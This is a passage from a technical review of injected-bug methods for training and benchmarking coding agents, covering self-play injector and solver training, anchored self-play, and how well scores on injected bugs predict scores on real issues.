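The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model behind one of the four bug sources, to both inject and repair bugs in 900 other BigCodeBench tasks. The injector could edit the correct solution however it liked, apart from a prompt asking for subtle bugs and a similar overall structure. The solver made four attempts at each bug, and the injector's reward depended on the results:

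- −1 if the program didn't run or passed all the tests
- −0.2 if none or all of the solver's attempts succeeded
- +1 if one, two or three attempts succeeded

As training progressed, the injector produced bugs that were harder for a fixed copy of the solver to repair, and the solver repaired more of the bugs from a fixed copy of the injector. But on BugSourceBench, the solver's resolve rate rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on human and human-edited bugs.

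| Resolve rate (%) | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Solver training only, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

In the paper's table, the model trained with self-play repairs about seven more human-authored bugs than the untrained model. The abstract describes self-play as "degrading" on these bugs because performance fell from an earlier peak. The table may show the model before most of that decline, since the researchers used a separate set of tasks to choose which saved version to test.

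Another self-play result, in the appendix, is much worse. The method and starting model appear to be the same, but the solver repaired only 31.7% of the human bugs, about 34 fewer than with no training, and averaged 20.9% overall. It did better than the self-play model in the table on bugs from Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which could come from a later point in training or an unstable run. Either way, ordinary self-play seems to give unreliable results.

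Self-play also did little for a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its average rose from 20.2% to 21.6%, but it repaired one fewer human bug and one fewer human-edited bug than before training. Results were better on DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 faulty Python programs based on programming puzzles. Self-play raised the Qwen model's resolve rate there from 55.0% to 58.7%, or by about 50 programs, so the skill does carry over to some extent to tasks from elsewhere.

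### What the tests can't check

The researchers blame the later losses on distribution drift. Tests can confirm that a bug breaks something, but not that anyone would ever write it. In the `page_count` example from the earlier sections, deleting the `- 1` makes the test with 20 items fail. An injector could make exactly the same test fail by adding these lines after the check on `per_page`:

```python
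    if n_items == 20:
        return 7
```

A developer is unlikely to write this bug by accident. But if the solver repairs it and the realistic bug in two of four attempts each, the injector gets the same reward for both, so the reward doesn't favor the realistic one. As the solver improves, strange bugs may be the easiest way to keep some attempts failing. The solver would then get more and more practice at finding bugs that rarely occur in real code.

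This explanation fits the results, but others could too. Training ran for about 120 steps with 64 tasks each, so each of the 900 tasks came up eight or nine times, and a model could also get worse by practising too long on the same short functions. The researchers did rule out the possibility that a single model can't both inject and repair bugs well, because ordinary self-play did no better when the injector and solver had separate weights.

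### Anchoring self-play to reference bugs

The proposed remedy, *anchored self-play*, uses 900 reference bugs from the training tasks, with equal numbers from the four sources. In some rounds, the solver gets a reference bug instead of a generated one. The injector learns nothing from those rounds because it didn't write the bug.

The injector also gets a bonus for valid bugs that resemble the reference bugs:

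r(b) = r₀(b) + λ · clip(sim(b) − B)

Here r₀(b) is the ordinary reward for bug b, and sim(b) measures, from 0 to 1, how close the bug's edit is to the five nearest reference edits. B is a running average of sim(b) over the injector's recent bugs, so a bug gets a bonus only if its similarity is above that average. The clip function limits extreme values, and the weight λ is 0.2.

The similarity bonus is small, but when the bugs for a task otherwise earn equal rewards, it alone determines what the injector learns. Suppose the injector writes four bugs for one task and each earns an ordinary reward of 1. Under GRPO, it would learn nothing from four equal rewards. If the clipped similarity terms are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, the rewards become 1.04, 1, 1 and 0.96. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

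Anchored self-play had the highest resolve rate on every source. It repaired about 36 more of the 508 bugs than ordinary self-play, mostly bugs from Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b. On human bugs, it led by only 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two tasks. The appendix gives a much worse result for ordinary self-play, which would put the lead on human bugs at more than 30 points. Anchoring clearly helps overall, but it is hard to say how much it helps with human bugs, which motivated the method.

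The two parts of the method work much better together than separately. Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, the similarity bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, and both together raised it to 36.1%. The researchers suggest that the bonus keeps the injector's bugs realistic while the reference bugs maintain the solver's skill. The exact size of each contribution is uncertain because the self-play results vary so much.

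Training on the reference bugs isn't enough by itself. The model in the table's second row also trained on them, and on bugs from an injector that never changed, and it averaged 27.9%. Fine-tuning a solver to reproduce the correct solutions to bugs from the four sources lowered its average to about 21%.

Restricting the injector to rule-based changes, like SWE-smith's procedural bugs, didn't work either. The solver averaged 23.4%, below the untrained model, although it did slightly better on human bugs. Rules prevent many realistic edits as well as the strangest ones.

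### Which reference bugs help, and how many?

The researchers also tried reference sets from only some of the sources:

| Reference bugs | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary self-play) | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Human only | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 32.0 |
| Model only | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 | 34.4 |
| All four sources | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

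(The paper gives the averages for human-only and model-only references the other way round, but they match the individual scores only in this order.)

Human references gave the best result on human bugs, though they beat the mixed set by only three tasks. On model-written bugs, the mixed set did clearly better than model-written references, so variety seems to matter as well as a close match to the target.

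Anchoring helped even with only 50 reference bugs, about a dozen from each source. Larger sets helped more, mainly on the Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b bugs. This would be useful if it also holds for whole repositories, because many companies could find 50 real bugs in their own code but few could find thousands.

Xiao and colleagues have some evidence that skill at repairing generated bugs carries over to other bug sources. Their solver reached 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified when the reward described in the previous section was based on only 20 trusted tasks, compared with 50.4% with 100 and 50.6% with 200.

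A reward based only on difficulty often favoured bugs in obscure library internals, which the solver occasionally fixed by luck. The reward based on trusted tasks instead favoured common mistakes, such as off-by-one errors and arguments in the wrong order. Something like drift can therefore happen in real repositories too.

### Why did Self-play SWE-RL keep improving?

Self-play SWE-RL improved on real issues throughout its training, which seems to contradict the Stanford result. Wei and colleagues trained for 150 steps, slightly more than the Stanford group's 120, so they didn't avoid drift by stopping sooner. But each of their steps covered far more text, and the whole repositories they used offer many more places for different bugs than the Stanford group's 900 short functions.

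Their model was also larger, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Size is probably not the main reason, because the 9-billion-parameter model in Xiao and colleagues' re-run didn't decline either.

A more likely reason is that the injector in Self-play SWE-RL makes bugs by removing existing code or undoing changes from the project's history. Either way, the solver has to restore something developers wrote, and undoing a change also brings back code they once used. This ties the bugs to real software without a separate reference set.

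Xiao and colleagues also adapted two less restricted methods to the same model and repositories. In one, based on the Absolute Zero system, the model freely proposed repair tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 45.0% by the second round, then fell to 44.4% in the third. The other, based on the SPIRAL system, treated injection and repair as a zero-sum game, and its score fell from 44.4% to 44.0%. These drops are only two or three tasks out of 500, but both methods' scores also fell on the other three benchmarks in the third round.

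Training on bugs from an unrestricted injector can still help. Even the version of Self-play SWE-RL whose injector was told only to introduce bugs improved on its starting model. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let an agent break machine-learning projects in any way it chose, then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting bugs. The share of the 300 real issues in SWE-bench Lite that the model resolved rose from 24% to 33%.

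Some of that gain may come from learning to use the scaffold, since Xiao and colleagues measured 29.7% for the untrained model in a different scaffold. Still, training on freely made bugs carried over to real issues from other kinds of software. Wu and colleagues made their bugs in advance, so even if the bugs were unrealistic, they couldn't become more so during training. An injector that keeps changing can drift away from real bugs if nothing constrains it to resemble them.

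Differences between the tests may also explain part of the disagreement. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro give one score for all their issues, so a model could get worse at some kinds of bug while its score rises. In the Stanford experiment, the average alone would have made ordinary self-play look like a modest success. On the other hand, BugSourceBench covers only single functions, so it doesn't test the ability to search through a large codebase, which may be much of what self-play in repositories teaches.

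### An older version of the problem

Researchers had already seen a similar gap in bug detectors, models that flag suspicious code. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) describes a detector trained on functions with randomly planted mistakes, such as a wrong variable. The detector was almost perfect on a test set with the same kind of planted mistakes.

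When real bugs from GitHub replaced the planted ones in the test, the detector's recall, the share of bugs it found, fell by 56%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, fell by only 7%. But half the functions in that test were faulty, whereas very few are in real projects. With a realistic proportion of correct code, precision was 3%.

He and colleagues then trained in two stages. The first used about 147,000 functions with planted bugs and the correct version of each. The second used only 626 real bugs, among about 119,000 correct functions. The table shows the results for wrong-variable bugs, with counts calculated from the percentages in the paper:

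| Training | Real bugs found (of 336) | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,470 |
| Planted and real bugs in a single stage | 81 | about 1,430 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly correct code | 21 | 59 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 46 | 71 |

Much of the improvement in precision came from training on mostly correct code, not from the realism of the bugs. The last two rows differ only in the bugs used in the second stage, so they isolate the effect of realism. With real bugs in that stage, the detector found more than twice as many of the test bugs and gave only 12 more warnings. It found 44% of the real wrong-operator bugs, such as `<` in place of `<=`, up from 6%.

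The planted bugs were still necessary, since a detector trained only on the real wrong-variable bugs never gave a warning. Training on planted and real bugs together in a single stage also worked poorly, because planted bugs outnumbered real ones by more than 200 to 1. Anchored self-play avoids this imbalance by giving the solver reference bugs at a set rate, however many bugs the injector makes.

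A trained injector didn't close the gap either. He et al. trained the same type of network on random bugs and on bugs from BugLab's trained injector. The network trained on random bugs correctly repaired 38 of the 336 real wrong-variable bugs, and the one trained on BugLab's bugs repaired 33.

Choosing synthetic bugs that resemble real ones seems more promising. *RXSynth* (2026), which describes a collection of Java bugs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which training on bugs selected this way gave better results than training on a larger, unfiltered set. In another of their tests, training on the full synthetic set made the model worse.

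## Do scores on injected bugs predict scores on real issues?

Benchmark scores can help estimate how often an agent will succeed at real work, compare agents, and identify the kinds of bug an agent can't repair. Scores on injected bugs are better for some of these purposes than others. They reliably separate strong models from much weaker ones, but the resolve rates can be far from those on real issues, where models of similar strength often rank in a different order.

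### How close are the resolve rates?

Sonwane and colleagues ran three models on their bug sets and on SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold:

| Resolve rate (%) | SWE-bench Verified | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 54.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 67.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 32.8 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 18.5 |

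(Another table in the paper gives Claude 70.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score comes from a different scaffold.)

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o resolved almost the same share of SWE-smith's bugs as of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified. But GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on SWE-smith than on SWE-bench Verified, so the match for the other two models may be a coincidence, and SWE-smith may not be a good substitute.

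All three models did worse on FeatAdd than on SWE-bench, by 11 to 26 points. The gap varies too much to convert a FeatAdd score into a SWE-bench score by adding a fixed number. Which set is hardest also depends on the model. Sonwane and colleagues describe FeatAdd as the hardest for all three, but GPT-4o did worse on BugInstruct, where an agent plants the bugs on purpose.

The gaps are much larger for the four newer models in *SWE-at-Scale*. The last column of this table is calculated from the scores and measures how well each set's ranking of the models agrees with SWE-bench Verified's:

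| Resolve rate (%) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0 | 94.0 | 91.8 | 69.6 | – |
| DeepSWE | 58.7 | 63.4 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 0.8 |
| LM Modify, bugs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.0 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale | 44.4 | 42.2 | 48.5 | 31.7 | 0.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 37.0 | 35.3 | 33.2 | 16.8 | 1.0 |

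DeepSWE is a set of 113 long tasks in 91 projects. The paper groups it with real-world tasks, but experts wrote the tasks and their solutions for the benchmark, so they aren't organic issues.

### Why can injected bugs be harder than real ones?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next resolves 97% of SWE-bench Verified but only 37% of the SWE-at-Scale+ tasks. Differences between projects can't explain the gap, because the researchers injected every bug into the same files that the real SWE-bench fixes changed. Edit size explains little of it, since the SWE-at-Scale+ edits are only slightly longer than the real ones.

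Memorization is one possible reason. OpenAI found that frontier models could reproduce some of the original SWE-bench fixes, while nobody had published fixes for these injected bugs. If a model remembers fixes, its SWE-bench Verified score overstates its skill, and its score on injected bugs may be more accurate.

Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. The LM Modify bugs are also new and come from the same files, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolved 80% of them and only 33% of the SWE-at-Scale+ bugs. Either the SWE-at-Scale+ bugs are harder, or more of their tasks are unfair.

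A generated report can easily make a task unfair. The model that writes the report is given the whole edit but the code of only one failing test. Suppose an edit to `page_count` deletes the `- 1` and also makes the function reject a page size of 1. If the report mentions only the extra page, an agent could fix everything the report describes and still fail a hidden test with one item per page.

Human reviewers removed many, though not all, of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which an agent could not work out the required behaviour from the report and the code. The SWE-at-Scale pipeline checks that a change makes a passing test fail, and people checked that the change was not trivial, but neither check shows that an agent could work out the required behaviour. The researchers present the low scores as a strength. Difficulty is useful in a benchmark that would otherwise be too easy, but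 a low score is informative only if a better agent could have scored higher.

### Do models keep their order?

Many users of a benchmark mainly want to know which model is best, so a benchmark with the wrong resolve rates can still be useful if it ranks the models correctly. The rank agreement in the table is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On LM Modify, DeepSeek-V4-Flash moves from third to first, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash each move down one place. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4.

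GPT-5.4-mini came last on every set in the paper, real or injected. It is also far behind the others on SWE-bench Verified, so scores on injected bugs did at least reflect this large difference. The other three models are within about 5 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, and their order changes from set to set.

Four models are too few to show which injection method ranks models best. A random order would give a correlation of 0.4 or more in 9 of 24 cases. If both rankings place GPT-5.4-mini last, the correlation can't fall below 0.2, however the other three are ordered. SWE-at-Scale+'s perfect agreement isn't conclusive either, because a random order of the other three models would match one time in six. The differences behind that agreement are also small, about 8 and 10 tasks out of 470.

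DeepSeek-V4-Flash's lead on LM Modify is harder to attribute to chance. It beats Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by 16 points there but trails it by 5 on SWE-bench Verified. It also came first on six of the paper's nine injected sets but third on both sets that people wrote. The model may be especially good at repairing faults within a single function, which is where LM Modify puts them.

The ranking of the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, also reversed. GPT-5 led by 12 to 13 points on the three injected sets but trailed by about 1 point (6 of 500 tasks) on SWE-bench Verified. Injection can't be the only reason, because GPT-5 also led by 5 points on R2E-Gym, where the faulty code comes from developers. Like the injected sets, R2E-Gym uses bug reports written by a model, which may suit GPT-5 better. Claude might also have benefited more from memorised fixes on SWE-bench Verified.

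BugLab's results are more encouraging. With one of its two network designs, four training methods ranked in the same order on injected and real bugs. But the test compared only versions of one small model. Models from different companies differ in many more ways, and some of those differences could affect scores only on certain kinds of bug.

### Does a model do better on its own bugs?

If a model recognises the kinds of mistakes it tends to make up, a benchmark built with that model would favour it. *SWE-at-Scale* allows a rough check because three models each produced a set of LM Modify bugs from the same files:

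| Resolve rate (%) | Bugs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Bugs by GPT-5.4-mini | Bugs by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9 | 75.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8 | 56.0 | 40.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.8 | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 64.0 | 66.8 | 64.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini resolved 56% of its own bugs, compared with 36% and 40% of the bugs in the other two sets. The other models' results changed far less between sets, so its bugs weren't much easier in general. The advantage can't come from the reports either, because no model attempted a task whose report it had written. On its own bugs, GPT-5.4-mini was only 3 points behind GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 24 on SWE-bench Verified.

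DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 2 to 5 points higher on its own bugs, and it led on all three sets, so its first place doesn't depend on having made the bugs. With LM Rewrite, where the bugs are accidental, neither model did best on its own. Perhaps a model that plants a bug on purpose chooses one it would think to look for, which it can't do when the bug is an accident. This is speculation, since there are only two models to compare, but a benchmark with bugs from several models would still be safer.

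### Real bugs and mutants in the same designs

In most comparisons of injected and organic bugs, the code differs as well as the type of bug. *RTLReviewBench*, the hardware comparison from the previous section, avoids this by using the same designs for both mutants and real mistakes in AI-written code.

The twelve reviewing models, which couldn't run the code, missed about three times as many real mistakes as mutants. Ten of the twelve missed fewer mutants than real mistakes. A benchmark made of mutants would therefore have made the models look safer than they are. The models also reviewed the correct version of each design, and their false alarm rates were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%, because the correct code was the same both times.

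A likely reason is that a mutant changes one visible token in code that is otherwise correct. If someone deletes the `- 1` from `page_count`, the remaining line looks like the usual way to round up, with a piece missing. A reviewer who knows the formula may notice this without working through any examples. When the model in the SWE-smith section rewrote the whole function, every line was sensible, but a check on the page size was missing. To find that, the reviewer has to compare the function with what the rest of the program expects.

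These results may not carry over to repair. An agent repairing a bug has a report, can run the program and may be able to see which function gives a wrong answer, so a fault that looks normal is less of an obstacle, though the agent still has to write a correct repair. The real mistakes in the comparison also came from Qwen coding models, not from engineers. All the reviews cover the same 42 designs, so a few unusual designs could have a large effect on the results.

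Real bugs can also give misleading scores. In an early version of the full *RTLReviewBench* set, most models seemed to have a blind spot for bugs from one code generator, missing 30% to 50% of them. All of these apparent misses came from three designs whose logic was correct and which failed their tests only because of how the simulator handles delays. Without an audit, a faulty label can't be distinguished from a hard bug, whether the bugs are real or injected.

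### What do agents find without a report?

Two agents with the same score may fail on different bugs. Bug-finding experiments give some idea of which kinds agents notice or overlook. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects from the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs already in the code that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents had to search the snapshots for bugs without being given any bug reports.

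An agent that searched a whole project in one session found less than 1% of these bugs. Splitting the projects into 740 groups of files, with a separate session for each, worked about ten times better. Even then, the best of ten models found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs.

Most of the other findings were also real bugs. A panel of models tried to reproduce a sample of findings by running the code, and confirmed 84% of those that matched no maintainer's fix. The researchers also graded 180 findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict. The match rate is low partly because maintainers will fix more of the snapshot's bugs in later years. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of their fixes would match only 26% to 47% of the time. Still, at the current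 pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade.

The two groups of bugs differ in type as well:

| Share of bugs (%) | Found by agents | Fixed by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5 | 9.9 |
| Unhandled degenerate value, such as an empty list | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 7.7 | 18.0 |
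| Missing entry in a lookup table or similar | 0.7 | 5.1 |

Agents mostly report errors they can see in a few lines of code, while maintainers more often fix cases that nobody had thought to handle. The bugs maintainers fix are also more likely to appear only in a particular environment (10.8%, compared with 4.7% for agents) or to require someone to look at the output (3.8%, compared with 0.7%).

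Pipelines that make local edits, as SWE-smith does with its rules and LM Modify, produce many bugs of the kind agents already notice. A benchmark made mainly of such bugs would have plenty of errors in arithmetic and comparisons but too few bugs where the code fails to handle a case.

A different mix of bug types could change agents' ranking as well as their scores. Suppose one agent repairs 90% of local errors and 50% of missing cases, while another repairs 80% and 70%. If four fifths of the bugs are local errors and the rest are missing cases, the first agent scores higher, 82% to 78%. If only two fifths are local errors, the second scores higher, 74% to 66%. A benchmark could reduce this problem by reporting a resolve rate for each type of bug, so that users can weight the types by how often they occur in their own projects.

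A pipeline can create missing-case bugs by deleting code, but only for cases that developers had already handled. In an earlier example, `page_count` returns `3.0` if a settings file gives the page size as `10.0`. No pipeline could make that bug by deleting a branch, because the developers never wrote a branch for that case. Other code, documentation and tests may also still refer to a deleted branch, which makes it easier to work out what is missing.

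Finding bugs is only indirectly related to repairing them. Once an agent learns from a bug report that a case is missing, adding the branch that handles it may be easy. Paina and colleagues' results suggest which bugs an injected benchmark is likely to leave out, but they don't show that agents would be worse at repairing those bugs.

### Injecting bugs to control the difficulty

A benchmark of injected bugs can be useful even if its scores don't predict scores on real issues. Its makers can put different bugs in the same project, or the same kind of bug in different places, and compare how well agents do. Such comparisons are rarely possible with real issues.

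In Qi and colleagues' WitnessGym, an agent has to write a test that exposes a known bug. The agent is told the bug's type and location and has up to three attempts. This skill is useful because developers have little reason to trust a bug report that nobody can reproduce.

On a sample of 900 bugs, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest success rate of the six agents, at 68.9%. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at 59.4%, and OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder-480B was last at 18.2%. These scores don't measure repair. They also don't isolate differences between the models, because most of the models ran in different scaffolds.

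The comparisons within the benchmark are more informative. Qi and colleagues looked separately at 400 bugs that each inverted a condition. When the test used to create the bug ran at most 40 of the project's functions, GPT-5.4 succeeded 80% of the time. When the test ran more than 120, the success rate fell to 52%, even though the agent received a list of those functions. This result is more likely to apply to real code too because judges barely beat chance at telling the injected patches from historical ones.

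In *BuggyMLE*, Wu and colleagues control difficulty by changing the number of bugs. They prepared 22 machine-learning projects in four versions, with 1, 5, 10 and between 23 and 60 bugs. A full repair has to restore at least 99% of the trained model's original performance and correct every bug that affects it. Three of the results show how much the number of bugs matters:

| Full repairs out of 22 | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
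|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on similar tasks | 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Much of this decline comes from requiring the agent to repair every bug. If an agent repairs each bug with probability q, independently of the others, it repairs all k bugs with probability qᵏ. With q = 0.8, that is 33% for 5 bugs and 11% for 10, or about 7 and 2 of the 22 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 7 and 3. Its lower score with 10 bugs therefore doesn't mean the individual bugs were harder.

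The models' ranking also changes between versions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead of Opus 5.5 with 10 bugs, and even the small trained model repaired one more project than Opus. With only 22 projects, these differences may be partly chance. They also reflect how the agents work, since Opus often restored most of the performance but left some bugs in place. Whether that counts as success depends on what the user wants, and real issues seldom require ten unrelated repairs at once.

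Wu and colleagues also tried to predict difficulty from the code, by combining ten measurements of project size, dependencies and patch size into an index. The index explained 95% of the variation in average scores across eight public benchmarks. Patch size and spread alone explained 76%. If this holds more generally, a pipeline can set the average score by adjusting the size of the edits. But eight benchmarks are very few for a formula with four fitted parameters, and *SWE-at-Scale*'s results don't match it well, because its slightly larger edits cut the average score of the four models from 88% to 42%.

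Some of BuggyMLE's difficulty comes from bugs that the agent's feedback doesn't reveal. Every model did worse on these silent bugs, which lower performance on the final test data but not on the validation data the agent can check. One bug shifted the labels by one position and left the validation score at 0.953, while the test score fell to 0.017. The models were also less likely to fix the bugs that a judging model rated most realistic. Less realistic bugs would therefore have overstated the agents' skill at this work.

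### Making new bugs for every evaluation

Injection can also supply new tasks, which is useful because any public benchmark can end up in training data. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents write new tasks for each other. One agent adds a feature and tests for it to a real project. In a new session, the same agent hides a bug in the feature and writes secret tests that detect it. A second agent then reviews the code without knowing that there is a bug. It wins if its revised version passes the project's tests, the feature's tests and the secret tests.

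The bug has to get past every test the reviewer can see, which avoids the main flaw of the usual test filter. The reviewer also can't succeed by deleting the feature, though that would probably work for many FeatAdd tasks. In one example from the database library SQLAlchemy, a new cache function treats a stored value of `None` as if nothing were stored.

Minn and colleagues ran a tournament of 1,500 turns between 11 combinations of model and scaffold, on 15 projects in five languages. Agents could gain points both by repairing other agents' bugs and by writing bugs that others missed:

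| Agent | Wins as reviewer | Wins as author | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 98.7% | 11.3% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent | 88.7% | 27.3% | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in mini-swe-agent | 91.9% | 18.5% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 87.3% | 7.3% | 8 |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to repair skill. Claude Opus 4.8 came second in mini-swe-agent because it was the best at hiding bugs, although DeepSeek V4 Pro won more often as a reviewer. In a different scaffold, Opus was almost as good a reviewer but came eighth. Only the reviewer column is relevant to choosing an agent to fix issues, and even that column includes automatic wins for the 281 turns in which the other agent failed to produce a valid task.

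There is some evidence that better models write harder tasks. Minn and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro attempt tasks written by three versions of GLM. It failed on 1 of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and 6 of 14 by GLM-5.3. If this continues, the benchmark could become harder as models improve, without anyone collecting new issues. But scores would then be hard to compare over time, because an agent could improve without its score rising if the tasks also got harder.

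Fairness is easier to check here than in most benchmarks of injected bugs. Before a task enters the tournament, a fresh copy of the model that wrote it has to find and repair the bug with only the information the reviewer will get. Minn and colleagues also examined 50 of the 158 turns in which the reviewer failed only the secret tests. The reviewer had missed the bug in 45 of them, the tests had rejected a valid repair in three, and the other two were unclear.

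The self-repair check also limits the benchmark, because an agent can submit only bugs that it can find itself. If agents tend to notice the same kinds of bug, as they did in Paina and colleagues' experiment, the check would remove many of the bugs they all overlook. A reviewer that wins 98.7% of its turns is very good at finding bugs that other agents can both hide and find, but it may still miss many bugs that users report.

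## Do agents work differently on an injected bug?

No study appears to have compared how the same agent works on matched injected and organic bugs. The available figures mostly show that agents work longer on harder bugs, whoever wrote the faulty code. The evidence is better on shortcuts, where an agent copies back the original code or looks up a fix instead of working one out.

### Steps per bug

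Sonwane and colleagues measured how many steps Claude Sonnet 4 took on four sets of bugs, and how often three models wrote an explanation alongside an action:

| Average per run | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| Explanations, Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 35.3 |
| Explanations, GPT-4o | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
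| Explanations, GPT-5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 14.5 |

R2E-Gym is the only set here with faulty code written by developers, and its step count falls between those of the injected sets. Step counts follow difficulty rather than the source of the bugs. Claude took the fewest steps on SWE-smith, where it solved 65.9% of the bugs, and the most on FeatAdd, where it solved 41.4%.

Part of this may come from failed runs, which tend to be longer. On real issues, Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run contains 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model-written text as the median solved run with the same model and scaffold. Suppose that Claude's solved runs lasted 30 steps and its failed runs 56, whatever the bug set. With a resolve rate of r, the average would be

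average steps = 30r + 56(1 − r)

This gives 38.9 steps for SWE-smith and 45.2 for FeatAdd, very close to the real figures, but its results for the other two sets are 1 to 3 steps too low. The run lengths are hypothetical, and the paper's text suggests that the averages may cover only successful runs. If so, failures can't explain the gap, but harder bugs could still take more work to solve.

GPT-5's explanations are harder to account for. It wrote more than 12 per run on BugInstruct and FeatAdd, at about 20 tokens each, but fewer than one per run on the other two sets, at more than 460 tokens each. Injection can't be the reason, because SWE-smith, one of those other two sets, also uses injected bugs. The researchers made BugInstruct and FeatAdd themselves, so they may have run those sets with different settings.

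Comparing runs on the same tasks removes much of the effect of task difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, Yang and colleagues found that their 32B student averaged 24.9 steps on the tasks it resolved, while its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 29.1. On the tasks that both resolved, the averages were 24.8 and 25.6, so most of the apparent difference in working style came from the teacher solving harder tasks. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyzed 499 attempts by agents to find the right file and likewise found that the agents' uncertainty varied more from task to task than from step to step.

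Step counts also reveal little about what an agent did. Dan and colleagues measured how three models spent their time on real issues. GLM-5.3 spent 30% to 58% of its time testing, building and checking code, depending on the scaffold, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. For all three models, running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success. Similar measurements on injected bugs would show whether agents search less or check less when fixing them.

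### How a student trained on injected bugs behaves

On real issues, the student model that Yang and colleagues trained on SWE-smith bugs often got stuck repeating one type of command, which its teacher model rarely did. File-viewing commands made up 73% of the longest repetitions, often where a search would have been quicker.

The student was much worse at finding the fault than at judging when to stop. About 53% of its failures were runs that hit a limit of 75 steps or $2. Many of these ended before the student had edited any source code, because it was still looking for the fault or trying to reproduce it. When the student ended the run itself, 60% of its patches were correct, close to the teacher's 63%.

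Yang and colleagues tried to break the loops with a modified scaffold that warned the student after four file views in a row, or six uses of any other command, and suggested searching instead. If the student carried on, the scaffold made it choose again, up to ten times. Repetition fell sharply, but the student resolved 192 tasks, about nine fewer than before. They suggest that the student may repeat commands because it is lost, rather than fail because it repeats them.

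The student probably did not copy the loops from its training data, since it trained only on successful runs by a teacher that rarely looped. The data may still have contributed to the looping by including too few long searches. SWE-smith's failing tests stay in the repository, and most of its bugs affect one function, so the teacher may seldom have needed to search for long. Successful runs also contain few examples of an agent recovering after it has gone wrong, but that is equally true of successful runs on organic bugs.

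The student's size and settings are at least as plausible an explanation. It could see only its five most recent tool outputs, so it might reopen a file because the earlier view was no longer in its context. It also ran at temperature 0, which makes a model more likely to repeat itself. The SWE-Lego student, which trained on a mixture of real and injected tasks, also came to fail mainly by running out of turns. Separating these causes would require training the same student on an equal number of trajectories from organic bugs and running it with the same settings.

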